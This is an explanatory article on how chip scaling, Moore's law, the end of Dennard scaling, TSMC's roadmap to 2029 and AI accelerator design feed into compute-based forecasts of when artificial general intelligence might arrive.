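# Chip Scaling, Compute Trends and Timelines to Artificial General Intelligence

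## The question and the quantities behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of AI that could do nearly all the cognitive work a skilled person can do. Nobody knows when or whether it will arrive. Many attempts to predict when start from computer hardware, because leading AI systems have improved as developers used more computation, and because people can count, price and extrapolate computation. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) splits the problem into how much computing power will exist at a given time and how that power turns into capability. It describes the first part as more tractable, because computing power has grown fairly steadily for at least a decade.

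The hardware question is whether progress in integrated circuits will soon make the machines for AGI feasible, and what date the growth of computing power suggests. Most of the confusion comes from mixing up amounts, speeds and prices, so it is important to keep their units distinct.

### Chips and arithmetic

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a small piece of silicon that carries many transistors and the wiring between them. Nvidia's H100, which has been widely used in AI development since 2022, has about 80 billion. Manufacturers reached such figures by doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. Chips use transistors to do arithmetic, which is what AI developers pay for.

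A neural network, the type of program behind modern AI, has billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and running one consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices). An AI accelerator is a chip built or adapted for this work. Graphics processing units (GPUs) such as the H100 are the best-known kind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, also includes Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), AMD's Instinct chips and Huawei's Ascend chips in its sales data.

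The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s means FLOP per second, which is a speed. Even specialists slip here. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, at one point describe thresholds for training compute, an amount, in operations per second. (Language models drafted most of that review's prose and the human team checked it.)

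A chip's quoted speed also depends on how many bits each number uses. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, puts the H100's peak near 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Using 8-bit numbers typically doubles a chip's speed. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit numbers, accurate to about seven decimal places, to keep old and new chips comparable. Epoch AI's database of models counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. Some of the growth in headline FLOP figures therefore comes from the move to shorter numbers.

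### Training and inference

Training sets a network's parameters. The network processes an example, then an algorithm measures the error in the output and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. These steps repeat many times. Inference is the use of the trained network.

A language model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter to process one token (a word or piece of a word). Working out the corrections takes about twice that, so training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues report 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP from a fuller count that includes the extra computation for long texts.

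Training and inference are no longer clearly separate. Developers now use inference to generate text for training other models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. "Reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 also use extra inference compute on each question, and Erben and colleagues accept that this has weakened the link between capability and the compute used in the main training phase.

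### What "feasible" can mean

Running and training Llama 3.1 405B require very different amounts of computing power. Producing ten tokens a second takes about 8 × 10¹² FLOP/s, less than 1% of one H100's peak. The parameters do not fit in one H100's memory, so in practice several chips share the job. Training the model on a single H100, at 40% of peak speed, would have taken about 3,000 years. Meta used 16,384 H100s, which at the same speed per chip would take a little over two months.

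A claim that hardware for AGI is feasible could mean that some machine is fast enough to run a human-level system, which depends on FLOP/s and memory. It could also mean that some machine is large enough to train such a system, which depends on the total FLOP it can perform in the time people are willing to wait. Erben and colleagues put current leading runs at two to four months and think it unlikely that any will exceed a year. Or the claim could mean that someone will pay to run the system, or to train it. One of these claims can easily be true without another. A supercomputer that matched the processing speed of a human brain would not establish whether a human-level system could be trained, and a government might train a system that no business could run at a profit.

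AI can become more affordable even if the best systems don't improve. Genewein and colleagues assume that each year chips deliver about 1.5 times more compute per dollar and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given job about threefold. They conclude that the cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If both trends lasted the whole decade, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. This calculation applies to today's workloads. Genewein and colleagues say more advanced systems may need much more compute, in which case current abilities could become cheap while hardly anyone could afford AGI.

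### Two ways to account for a training run

One identity counts chips:

**Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in real work. The chips fall short of peak speed because data takes time to move through memory and some calculations have to wait for others. Erben and colleagues give 20–60% for language models. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, gives 30–50% for large runs.

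A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, delivers 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at 40% utilisation. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a training run on this cluster would total about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly nine times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. xAI had a cluster of this size in July 2024, with 100,000 H100s in one installation.

The other identity follows the money:

**Training compute = hardware spending × price-performance × share of the hardware's life that the run uses**

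Price-performance is usually given as speed per dollar, so it has to be converted to total FLOP per dollar. Suppose for convenience that each of those chips costs $25,000 and has a useful life of 1,000 days. A dollar then buys 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s of peak speed, which at 40% utilisation yields about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP over the chip's life. The whole cluster costs $2.5 billion and the run takes up a tenth of its life, so the total is again about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The example also shows why published training costs differ so much. The developer needs $2.5 billion of chips for the run, but the run uses up only $250 million of their value.

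The spending identity separates causes of growth that the chip count combines. A developer can get ten times more training compute by spending ten times more or by waiting for chips that deliver ten times more compute per dollar. What investors will finance limits the first option, while physics and engineering limit the second. A longer training run also helps, but it can't use more than 100% of the hardware's life.

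Price-performance figures are calculated in different ways. Our World in Data divides theoretical peak speed by purchase price, leaving out electricity, cooling and infrastructure. Epoch AI divides the total performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by total spending on them, so a new chip affects the average only as buyers switch to it.

### Converting growth rates

Sources quote growth as a yearly factor, a doubling time or a number of orders of magnitude per year, an order of magnitude (OOM) being a factor of ten. If a quantity grows by a factor *g* each year, then

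- OOM per year = log₁₀ *g*
- doubling time in years = 0.301 ÷ (OOM per year)

The number 0.301 is log₁₀ 2. The table applies the conversion to Moore's law and three trends from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

| Trend | Factor per year | Doubling time | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip under Moore's law | 1.41× | 2 years | 0.15 |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 0.17 |
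| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 |
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 |

Orders of magnitude are the most convenient unit because they can be added, while factors have to be multiplied. They also make it easy to express measurement errors as time. Few developers publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it, and Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they might be. The best estimates are accurate to within a factor of 3, or about eight months of growth at 0.7 OOM per year. The worst, including the one for OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, are accurate only to within a factor of about 31, or roughly two years of growth. Errors that large are uncomfortable but tolerable for a trend that runs over many years, and matter more when someone infers a slowdown or acceleration from two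 or three recent models.

### The shape of a compute-based forecast

Every forecast of this kind compares the compute available for training with an estimate of the compute needed to train AGI. The available compute grows with spending and with better chips. The requirement falls over time as algorithmic progress makes it possible to reach the same performance with fewer FLOP. The forecast date is when the available compute meets the requirement.

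Many forecasters prefer to hold the requirement still and credit algorithmic progress to the supply. They multiply physical compute by the algorithmic gain since some reference year and call the product effective compute. The sum comes out the same either way:

**Years to wait = orders of magnitude still missing ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year**

Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for chips, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. They stress that each factor is uncertain. As an illustration, if AGI needed a million times more effective compute than today's largest run (6 OOM), reaching that level would take just under six years with all three factors growing, about nine if investment stopped growing, and 34 if only chips improved.

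By the same calculation, a requirement ten times higher than the estimate would delay the date by about one year if all three factors keep growing, and by nearly six years if only chips improve. An accurate estimate therefore matters much more to a forecaster who expects spending to level off than to one who expects the current pace to last.

Sarma and colleagues credit these models with using measurable quantities and requiring forecasters to state assumptions that others can dispute. Their main criticism is of the estimates of how much compute AGI would require. Forecasters often base these on the computing power of the human brain, but estimates of that power differ by orders of magnitude, and nobody has demonstrated that brain-sized compute would produce AGI. The available compute could therefore exceed the estimated requirement with little effect.

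The curves may also not be independent. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) replaces the single requirement with a function from effective compute to time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, and ties algorithmic progress to the compute that laboratories spend on experiments. In such a model, a hardware slowdown both shrinks training runs and slows the search for better algorithms. This holds only if experiments, rather than researchers, are the bottleneck. That assumption rules out the scenario, which some people expect, where AI systems do the research themselves and find better algorithms without more hardware.

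### What counts as AGI

The requirement also depends on what the system has to do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted areas and scores GPT-4 at 27% and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 57%, with both at zero on storing new long-term memories. These 2025 scores are little guide to current models, but a zero in one area complicates compute-based forecasting because it isn't obvious that more FLOP would fix it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) likewise uses all the cognitive capabilities that humans have as its standard. OpenAI's charter instead refers to most economically valuable work, without specifying what "most" covers or whether it includes physical work such as plumbing.

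Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave physical skill out of their definition of AGI. *Physical AI* (2026) makes it central, requiring "physical AGI" to act effectively across tasks, environments and kinds of body, and to gain new competence without a redesign for each task. This difference in definition could matter more than everything else in the calculation. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) presents an economic model in which replacing one unit of human work takes a finite amount of compute for cognitive tasks, far more for physical tasks, and an infinite amount for some physical tasks. If AGI has to do all of them, no amount of compute will ever be enough. The paper assumes these amounts and does not measure them, so it is not evidence that robots need that much compute.

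Surveys show the same pattern. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047, and for "full automation of labor" it was 2116. Part of that 69-year gap is real, since full automation requires businesses to adopt the technology after it is invented. The wording probably also contributes, because different framings of the same definition can move answers by ten to fifteen years. Sarma and colleagues themselves describe high-level machine intelligence inconsistently, in one place as outperforming humans at every task and in another as doing most professions as well as a typical person.

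They also distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects society. Compute-based forecasts mostly address the first of these. An engineer who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

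## How transistor scaling works and what it still delivers

For about forty years, chip makers improved their products by making transistors smaller, because smaller transistors were cheaper and faster and used less power. This pattern of combined gains ended in the mid-2000s. Manufacturers still fit more transistors into each square millimetre, but more slowly than before, and each step brings smaller gains in speed and power.

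### What Gordon Moore plotted

Gordon Moore ran research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components (transistors, resistors and so on) a chip should have to minimize the cost of each one. For simple circuits, the silicon and packaging cost about the same regardless of the number of components, so adding more lowers the cost per component. But adding components also makes more chips faulty, and beyond some point the losses outweigh the savings. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip.

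A simplified model (not Moore's own) shows why the cost per component has a minimum. Suppose each component has a probability *p* of being faulty, and one fault ruins the chip. A chip with *n* components then works with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the cost per working component is proportional to 1 ÷ [*n*(1 − *p*)ⁿ]. This is lowest when *n* is about 1/*p*. At a fault rate of 2%, components are cheapest on a chip with about 50 of them. To make them cheapest on a chip with 65,000, the manufacturer has to cut the fault rate to about one in 65,000.

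Moore graphed over time the number of components per chip at which each component cost least. His line ran through five points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, and the first was a single transistor, as Moore explained in his *1995 SPIE Speech*. The number had roughly doubled every year. He forecast that it would reach about 65,000 by 1975, sixteen doublings after 1959. He also expected the cost per component to fall by nine tenths in the first five years of the forecast.

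Moore's ten-year forecast held up, although it rested on only five data points. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) reported that the doubling had continued and split the 65,000-fold increase into its causes. Chips had grown about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely, which together explain a 640-fold increase. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", which included wasting less of the chip on isolation and wiring. Designers had almost run out of wasted space, and he expected no more than another factor of four from this source. He therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. His figures support this, since the 640-fold increase from larger chips and finer lines, spread over 16 years, is one doubling every 21 months.

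Moore's law is an observation about what companies found it profitable to build. In 1965 Moore thought engineers could raise the share of working chips as high as was economically justified, without any new science. In 1975 he expected defects to keep falling as long as reducing them was worth the money. Chip companies later used the trend to plan research and set targets, which helped keep it going. The trend can end because the next generation of chips costs too much, even if physics would allow it.

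### Why smaller transistors did not run hotter

Each transistor has a channel that carries current and an electrode, called the gate, that turns the current on and off. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the channel. To switch the transistor, the circuit has to move charge onto or off the gate and the wires attached to it. The charge this takes per volt is the capacitance.

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers divide all of a transistor's dimensions, and its voltage, by the same number *k*. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a report from a US scientific advisory body, reprints their results and gives 1.4 as the typical value of *k* for one generation. The steps are:

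- A transistor takes up 1/*k*² of the area, so *k*² times as many fit in the same space.
- Capacitance is proportional to the gate's area divided by the insulator's thickness. That is (1/*k*²) ÷ (1/*k*), or 1/*k*.
- Current also falls to 1/*k*. Switching time is capacitance × voltage ÷ current, which comes to 1/*k*, so the clock can run *k* times faster.
- The energy of one switch is proportional to capacitance × voltage², which is 1/*k*³.
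- With *k* times as many switches per second, the power of one transistor is 1/*k*².

Since *k*² times as many transistors each use 1/*k*² of the power, the power per unit of area stays the same. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) writes this as a single product:

**Power per area = transistors per area × capacitance × clock frequency × voltage² = *k*² × 1/*k* × *k* × 1/*k*² = 1**

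So each generation gave twice as many transistors, each running 1.4 times faster, for about 2.8 times as much switching on a chip that cost about the same and used the same power. Moore had noticed part of this in 1965, when he wrote that smaller dimensions would allow higher speeds at the same power per unit of area.

Real chips followed the rule only loosely. Manufacturers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s so that new chips would work with existing equipment. Even after the voltage began to fall with transistor size, processors ran hotter because designers raised clock speeds faster than the transistors improved. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a 2005 paper by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues at Stanford, Intel and IBM, estimates that power density rose about 30-fold.

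### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns off by raising an energy barrier that electrons cannot easily cross. The height of the barrier corresponds to the threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which the transistor turns on. But electrons have a range of energies, and a few always leak over the barrier. The width of that range depends on temperature but not on the transistor's size, and is equivalent to about 26 millivolts at room temperature.

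Dennard's rule could not shrink this quantity. According to the National Research Council, leakage increases tenfold for every 100 millivolts that engineers take off the threshold voltage. Thresholds used to be around 800 millivolts, where leakage was too small to matter. Lowering the threshold to 200 millivolts multiplies the leakage by about a million, on chips that also have far more transistors.

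Lowering the supply voltage without also lowering the threshold voltage would have slowed the chip, because a transistor's speed depends on the gap between the two. Until the 130-nanometre generation of the early 2000s, supply voltage followed a rule that Horowitz and colleagues give as 10 volts per micrometre of feature size, or 1.3 volts at 130 nanometres. At 20 nanometres the same rule gives 0.2 volts, which is about the threshold voltage, so the transistor would barely turn on. Designers now balance leakage against switching energy. Total power is lowest when leakage is about 30% of switching power, so much of the leakage in a fast chip is deliberate.

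The table shows what one generation of shrinking does with and without the fall in voltage.

| Change over one generation (*k* = 1.4) | Voltage falls | Voltage fixed, clock speeds up | Voltage fixed, clock unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| Clock speed | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1× |
| Energy per switch | 0.36× | 0.71× | 0.71× |
| Power per transistor | 0.5× | 1× | 0.71× |
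| Power per area | 1× | 2× | 1.4× |

With the voltage fixed, a designer who wants the faster clock can use only half the chip before reaching the old power limit. Most designers gave up the faster clock. The practical ceiling has been around 4 GHz since 2006, according to lecture slides from the University of Missouri–St. Louis. If clock speeds had kept rising by 1.4 times every two years, they would now exceed 100 GHz.

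Growth in clock speeds would probably have slowed in the 2000s even with transistors that did not leak, though less abruptly. In the late 1980s one clock cycle lasted as long as 60 to 90 basic gate delays, and by 2003–04 designers had cut this to between 12 and 25. They could not have made many more cuts of that size. Processors had also reached about 130 watts, which the National Research Council gives as the limit for air cooling at the time.

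Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip, because a single fast processor wastes energy. If both were built in the same technology, Intel's Pentium 4 would be about six times faster than its older i486 but would use 23 times as much power, or roughly four times the energy per instruction. Several simple processors can do more work for the same energy if software can divide the work among them, but a lot of ordinary software can't. The matrix multiplication used in AI divides easily, so the end of rising clock speeds affected AI less than most other computing.

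*Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (The Shape of Code, 2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, because chips would eventually have melted. That seems right for the period when clock speeds and transistor counts rose together, but it is too strong as a general rule. Transistor counts have kept rising for twenty years without Dennard scaling. Designers kept clock speeds nearly constant, found other ways to save energy and accepted hotter chips.

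### How manufacturers still add transistors

Current could also leak through the insulating layer under the gate. In *MOS Scaling*, Thompson, Packan and Bohr of Intel warned that layers of silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator, would become so thin that electrons would tunnel through them. They also pointed to the solution that manufacturers later adopted, "high-k" materials, which can be thicker than silicon dioxide and still give the gate the same electrical control.

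Engineers next changed the transistor's shape to give the gate better control of the channel. In a flat transistor, the gate sits on top of the channel and controls its underside poorly. In a FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate on three sides. In a nanosheet or "gate-all-around" transistor, the channel is a stack of thin sheets, each surrounded by the gate. Better control reduces leakage at a given threshold, so engineers can shorten the channel further. But the thermal voltage is still about 26 millivolts at room temperature, so even a perfect gate needs about 60 millivolts to cut the current tenfold, compared with the National Research Council's practical figure of about 100. Better gate control therefore allows only a limited further reduction in operating voltage for transistors that turn off in the same way.

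Printing also improved. Manufacturers make circuit patterns by projecting light onto silicon, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, down from 193 in the previous generation. A newer type, High-NA EUV, has wider-angle optics that print finer lines still. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's AI chips, plans to do without it until at least 2029. SemiWiki's *TSMC A14 Process Technology Wiki* says that TSMC will instead build up fine patterns with several exposures on its current machines, because this is cheaper and simpler. TrendForce's *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (2026) reports the same choice for the two processes after A14. TSMC has decided that the newer machines are not yet worth the money, the kind of calculation Moore described in 1965.

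Most chips carry both power and signals in the wiring layers above the transistors, where they share limited space. Backside power delivery moves the power lines to the back of the chip, which frees space at the front. AnandTech's *TSMC's 1.6nm Technology Announced for Late 2026* compares the available designs. Intel's version connects the power to the transistor's contact, while TSMC's "Super Power Rail" connects it directly to both ends of each transistor's channel. TSMC's design saves the most area but is the most complex and expensive to make.

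The names of process nodes (generations of manufacturing technology) make this progress look larger than it is. TSMC's N2 is named after 2 nanometres. Starting with A16, TSMC names its nodes in ångströms (tenths of a nanometre), as Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Uncorks A16 With Super Power Rail* reported. None of these numbers measures anything on the chip. If they did, going from N2 (20 ångströms) to A14 (14 ångströms) would double the density, since (20 ÷ 14)² is about 2, but TSMC promises an increase of a little over 20%.

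### TSMC's roadmap to 2029

Two company announcements, TSMC (2025) and TSMC (2026), set out most of the plan.

| Node | Volume production | What it is | Stated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | Late 2025 | TSMC's first nanosheet node | Baseline |
| A16 | 2027 | Improved N2 with backside power | No figure in these announcements |
| A14 | 2028 | New full generation, without backside power | Over N2: up to 15% more speed or up to 30% less power; over 20% more logic density |
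| N2U | 2028 | Refinement of N2 | Over N2P, an earlier refinement: 3–4% more speed or 8–10% less power; 2–3% more logic density |
| A13 | 2029 | Shrunken A14 | Over A14: 6% less area |
| A12 | 2029 | A14 with backside power | No figure in these announcements |

Sources disagree about when TSMC's A16 process will enter production. TSMC originally aimed for the second half of 2026. In Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*, TSMC executive Kevin Zhang says the process will be ready in 2026 but that volume production depends on customers and should start in 2027. Wallstreetcn's *Tailored for AI High-Performance Computing, TSMC's 1.6nm-class A16 Process Targets Mass Production* (2026), published four months later, puts mass production in the fourth quarter of 2026. The gap is small, and "production" may refer to different stages in the two reports.

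A14 matters more, because it is the only entirely new generation on the list after N2. In Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology* (2025), Zhang says A14 will be 1.23 times as dense as N2 for logic and at least 1.2 times as dense for mixed designs. That is a gain of about 6% to 7% a year over the roughly three years between the two generations. Moore's law would require 41% a year, or 2.8 times over the same three years. At TSMC's planned rate, density would take 10 to 11 years to double.

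Including A13 hardly changes the result. A chip that takes up 6% less area is about 1.06 times as dense, so density would grow by a factor of about 1.28 in total between late 2025 and 2029, which is again 6% a year. That is about 0.03 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 0.15 under Moore's law.

Energy efficiency improves faster than density. If A14 cuts power by 30% at the same speed, each unit of energy does 1.43 times as much work, a gain of nearly 13% a year. At 25%, the low end of SemiWiki's range for the saving, the gain would be 10% a year. Both figures are well below those of Dennard scaling, under which a single generation cut the energy of each switch by almost two thirds. Customers have to choose between the full power saving and the full 15% increase in speed. AI chip performance per dollar has lately grown by about half each year, so denser transistors could supply only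 a small part of any similar growth in the next few years.

### Whether Moore's law has ended

In September 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Moore's law was dead, while Pat Gelsinger, then chief executive of Intel, said it was not. Both had products to defend, and they could use different measures to judge whether the law still held.

Measured by transistors per chip, Moore's law arguably held until at least 2022. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has about 80 billion, so the count doubled about every two years for half a century. But the H100 is also nearly 70 times larger, at 814 square millimetres against about 12, so transistor density doubled only roughly every 2.7 years.

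Chips cannot get much larger, because the H100 is already close to the "reticle" limit, the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once. Manufacturers now join several chips in one package instead, which Moore suggested in 1965 might be a cheaper way to build large systems. TSMC makes packages 5.5 times the reticle size today and plans one 14 times the reticle size for 2028, with about ten large computing chips and 20 stacks of memory. Larger packages will keep the number of transistors per package rising quickly, but customers pay for the additional silicon, so this growth is little evidence that transistors are getting cheaper.

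Moore originally measured cost, and the evidence on cost is less favourable. The cost of a transistor is the cost of a processed wafer (the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips) divided by the number of working transistors on it. When density doubled, a wafer could cost almost twice as much and each transistor would still be cheaper. With A14, a rise of a little over 20% in wafer cost would cancel the saving, if the same share of chips worked. The price of chip-making tools, mainly lithography machines, has doubled about every four years, which is a rise of nearly 70% over three years. Faster machines offset some of this, and tools are only part of what a wafer costs. Tom's Hardware expects A16 to cost more than the N2 processes it builds on. TSMC and its customers negotiate wafer prices in private, so outsiders can't be sure, but the cost per transistor at the leading edge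 looks more likely to stay flat or rise than to keep falling steeply.

Companies may keep buying new nodes even if the cost per transistor stops falling, because a transistor that costs the same but uses 30% less power is still attractive to the owner of a large data centre. Chips could therefore keep improving long after the economic trend Moore described has stopped.

Some experts who predicted the end of Moore's law were wrong, as people who expect it to survive often point out. The National Research Council cites a 2009 press report in which Intel's chief executive said silicon would be the basis of processors for one more decade, and processors still use silicon. The warning about silicon dioxide was correct about the material, but manufacturers replaced it.

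Engineers got around a limit that came from one material, but they have not got around the limit on voltage, which comes from the thermal energy of electrons in every transistor of this type. A comment on the LessWrong forum, *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, points out that Dennard's 1974 paper already mentioned leakage as a limit. In 1995 Dennard and two co-authors expected leakage to remain manageable until about 2004, which was very nearly right. Nobody has since restored the old scaling, and Dennard, Cai and Kumar later reworked the rules for a supply voltage that no longer falls.

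The case for a slowdown today also rests on better evidence than most earlier warnings did, because it comes from the plans of the leading manufacturer, which has an incentive to present its products favourably and describes its gains as "up to" 15% and 30%. A surprise before 2029 is unlikely. The National Research Council estimated in 2011 that any fundamentally new device would need at least a decade to reach volume production, so a transistor replacement that could change this roadmap would already have to be far along in development. Leading-edge logic density will no longer double every two years, at least for the rest of this decade.

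## Why AI chips improved faster than transistors

Between 2012 and 2024, the peak speed of Nvidia's leading AI chip rose about 5,000-fold, doubling roughly every year. Better transistors account for a factor of about three of this increase. Most of the rest came from using numbers with fewer bits and redesigning chips around matrix multiplication, and some came from putting more silicon into each product. Chip designers can repeat only some of these gains, so the past rate is not a reliable guide to the next few years.

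### The sources of a 5,000-fold gain

Nvidia's K20X of 2012 performed about 4 trillion operations a second, and its B200 of 2024 performs 20,000 trillion. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, breaks the difference down by cause in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024). The table below lists his factors, and the last column gives each factor's share of the total in orders of magnitude.

| Source of gain | Factor | Share |
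|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats, from 32 bits to 4 | 32× | 41% |
| Instructions that each do more work | 12.5× | 30% |
| Manufacturing process, from 28 nm to 4 nm | 3× | 13% |
| Skipping zeros ("sparsity") | 2× | 8% |
| Larger area of silicon | 2× | 8% |

The total overstates the gain at equal precision because it compares 32-bit operations on the K20X with 4-bit operations on the B200. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the B200 is only about 16 times faster, according to Epoch AI's listed chip speeds. The factors are also rough, since all of them except silicon area describe savings in energy per operation, and together these come to 2,400-fold, while Dally puts the overall gain in energy efficiency at 1,250-fold.

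The factor of three for manufacturing probably understates what transistors contributed. Dally based it on performance per watt, which improved by about 10% a year. Denser transistors also let designers fit more arithmetic units into the same area, but his list has no separate entry for that.

It is also unclear how much of the credit belongs to number formats and how much to chip design. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Dally (2023) broke down the 1,000-fold gain in the decade up to the H100, attributing a factor of 16 to formats and 12.5 to complex instructions. The trade publication The Next Platform attributed only a factor of 4 to formats, for the reduction from 32 bits to 8, and 100 to architecture. Both attributed a factor of about 2.5 to manufacturing.

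### Shorter numbers

To multiply two binary numbers, a circuit multiplies every bit of one by every bit of the other and adds up the results. Halving the number of bits therefore cuts the work to about a quarter. In Dally's figures, a 32-bit floating-point multiplication uses 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and needs a circuit of 7,700 square micrometres. At 16 bits it uses 1.1 picojoules and 1,640 square micrometres. The energy needed to move a number falls more slowly, in proportion to the number's length. In practice, halving the bits has only roughly doubled a chip's peak speed.

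Four-bit numbers are less accurate because they can take only 16 values. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, has a 4-bit format called NVFP4 in which each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, for an average of 4.5 bits per number. Clipping, which replaces extreme values with more moderate ones, also helps. Most numbers in a neural network lie close to zero, so a scale wide enough for the few outliers would leave most of the 16 values almost unused. Clipping the outliers adds some error but makes all the common numbers more accurate. Dally (2026), in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, said that good clipping makes four bits almost as accurate as six. Nvidia claims that NVFP4 comes close to 8-bit accuracy.

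Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would reach a single bit. Dally sees room for several more doublings in performance and points out that some coding schemes use less than one bit per symbol, but he concedes that the industry has already taken some of the easy steps. Scale factors would also take up a larger share of the bits in shorter formats. A 2-bit format with the same scale factors as NVFP4 would average 2.5 bits per number, only 1.8 times shorter than NVFP4. Dally also proposes logarithmic numbers, which turn multiplication into addition, but at four bits they reduce the largest rounding error only from 13% to 9%. One or two more doublings from number formats seem plausible, but not another 32-fold gain.

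Shorter number formats have also helped inference more than training. Dally's slides list a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at 720 petaFLOP/s (1 petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) for training and about 1,400 petaFLOP/s for inference. The training figure is 10 petaFLOP/s per chip, the chip's 8-bit speed.

### Matrix units and sparsity

Before a processor can calculate anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. In Dally's figures, which assume an older manufacturing process, this takes about 30 picojoules on a GPU, while one 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 1.5. Preparation therefore uses about 95% of the energy.

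Nvidia's V100 of 2017 introduced an instruction that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds the result to a third. Its 64 multiplications and 64 additions take 110 picojoules, while preparation still takes 30 picojoules. The energy per operation fell about 14-fold, and preparation's share fell to 21%. Nvidia calls the circuits that carry out these instructions tensor cores. According to Epoch AI, chips run on average 11 times faster with 16-bit tensor cores than with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. It attributes about half of the overall improvement since then to tensor cores and shorter formats.

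Nvidia cannot repeat this gain. Dally puts the overhead on current chips at about 11%, so removing it all would save only about a tenth of the energy. Designers can still reassign silicon from arithmetic that AI developers rarely use. Blackwell Ultra, a 2025 revision of Blackwell, does 8-bit integer arithmetic at about a thirtieth of the original's speed, presumably because Nvidia made room for more 4-bit arithmetic. This approach is limited too, because designers can reassign each circuit only once.

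Many parameters in a trained network are close to zero, and sparsity takes advantage of this. A developer sets two out of every four parameters to zero and trains the network a little more so that the others compensate. The chip then skips the zeros, which doubles its peak speed. The doubling applies only to networks pruned in this pattern, and AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* leaves it out when comparing chips. Nvidia could try to skip a larger share of the parameters, but Dally spent four or five years looking for a way to exploit irregular patterns of zeros, and only the rigid two-in-four pattern worked in practice.

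### More silicon, power and wiring

Part of the improvement comes from a change in what Nvidia sells as one chip. The B200 contains two pieces of silicon, or dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can expose. A fast connection lets software treat them as a single GPU. The Next Platform estimated that each die is about 25% faster than the previous-generation H100 when both use the same number format. Having two dies makes the B200 about 2.5 times as fast as the H100, and using 4-bit numbers doubles that to about 5 times.

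TSMC plans larger packages that can hold more dies. Because customers pay for each die, these packages will raise speed per chip much more than speed per dollar.

Higher power has also made AI chips faster, because more electricity lets more transistors switch at once. AnandTech lists power limits of 400 watts for Nvidia's A100 of 2020, 700 for the H100 and 1,000 for the B200. From the A100 to the B200, 16-bit speed rose about sevenfold, but speed per watt rose only 2.8-fold. Data centre owners can keep raising the power of each chip as long as they can supply the electricity and cool the chips.

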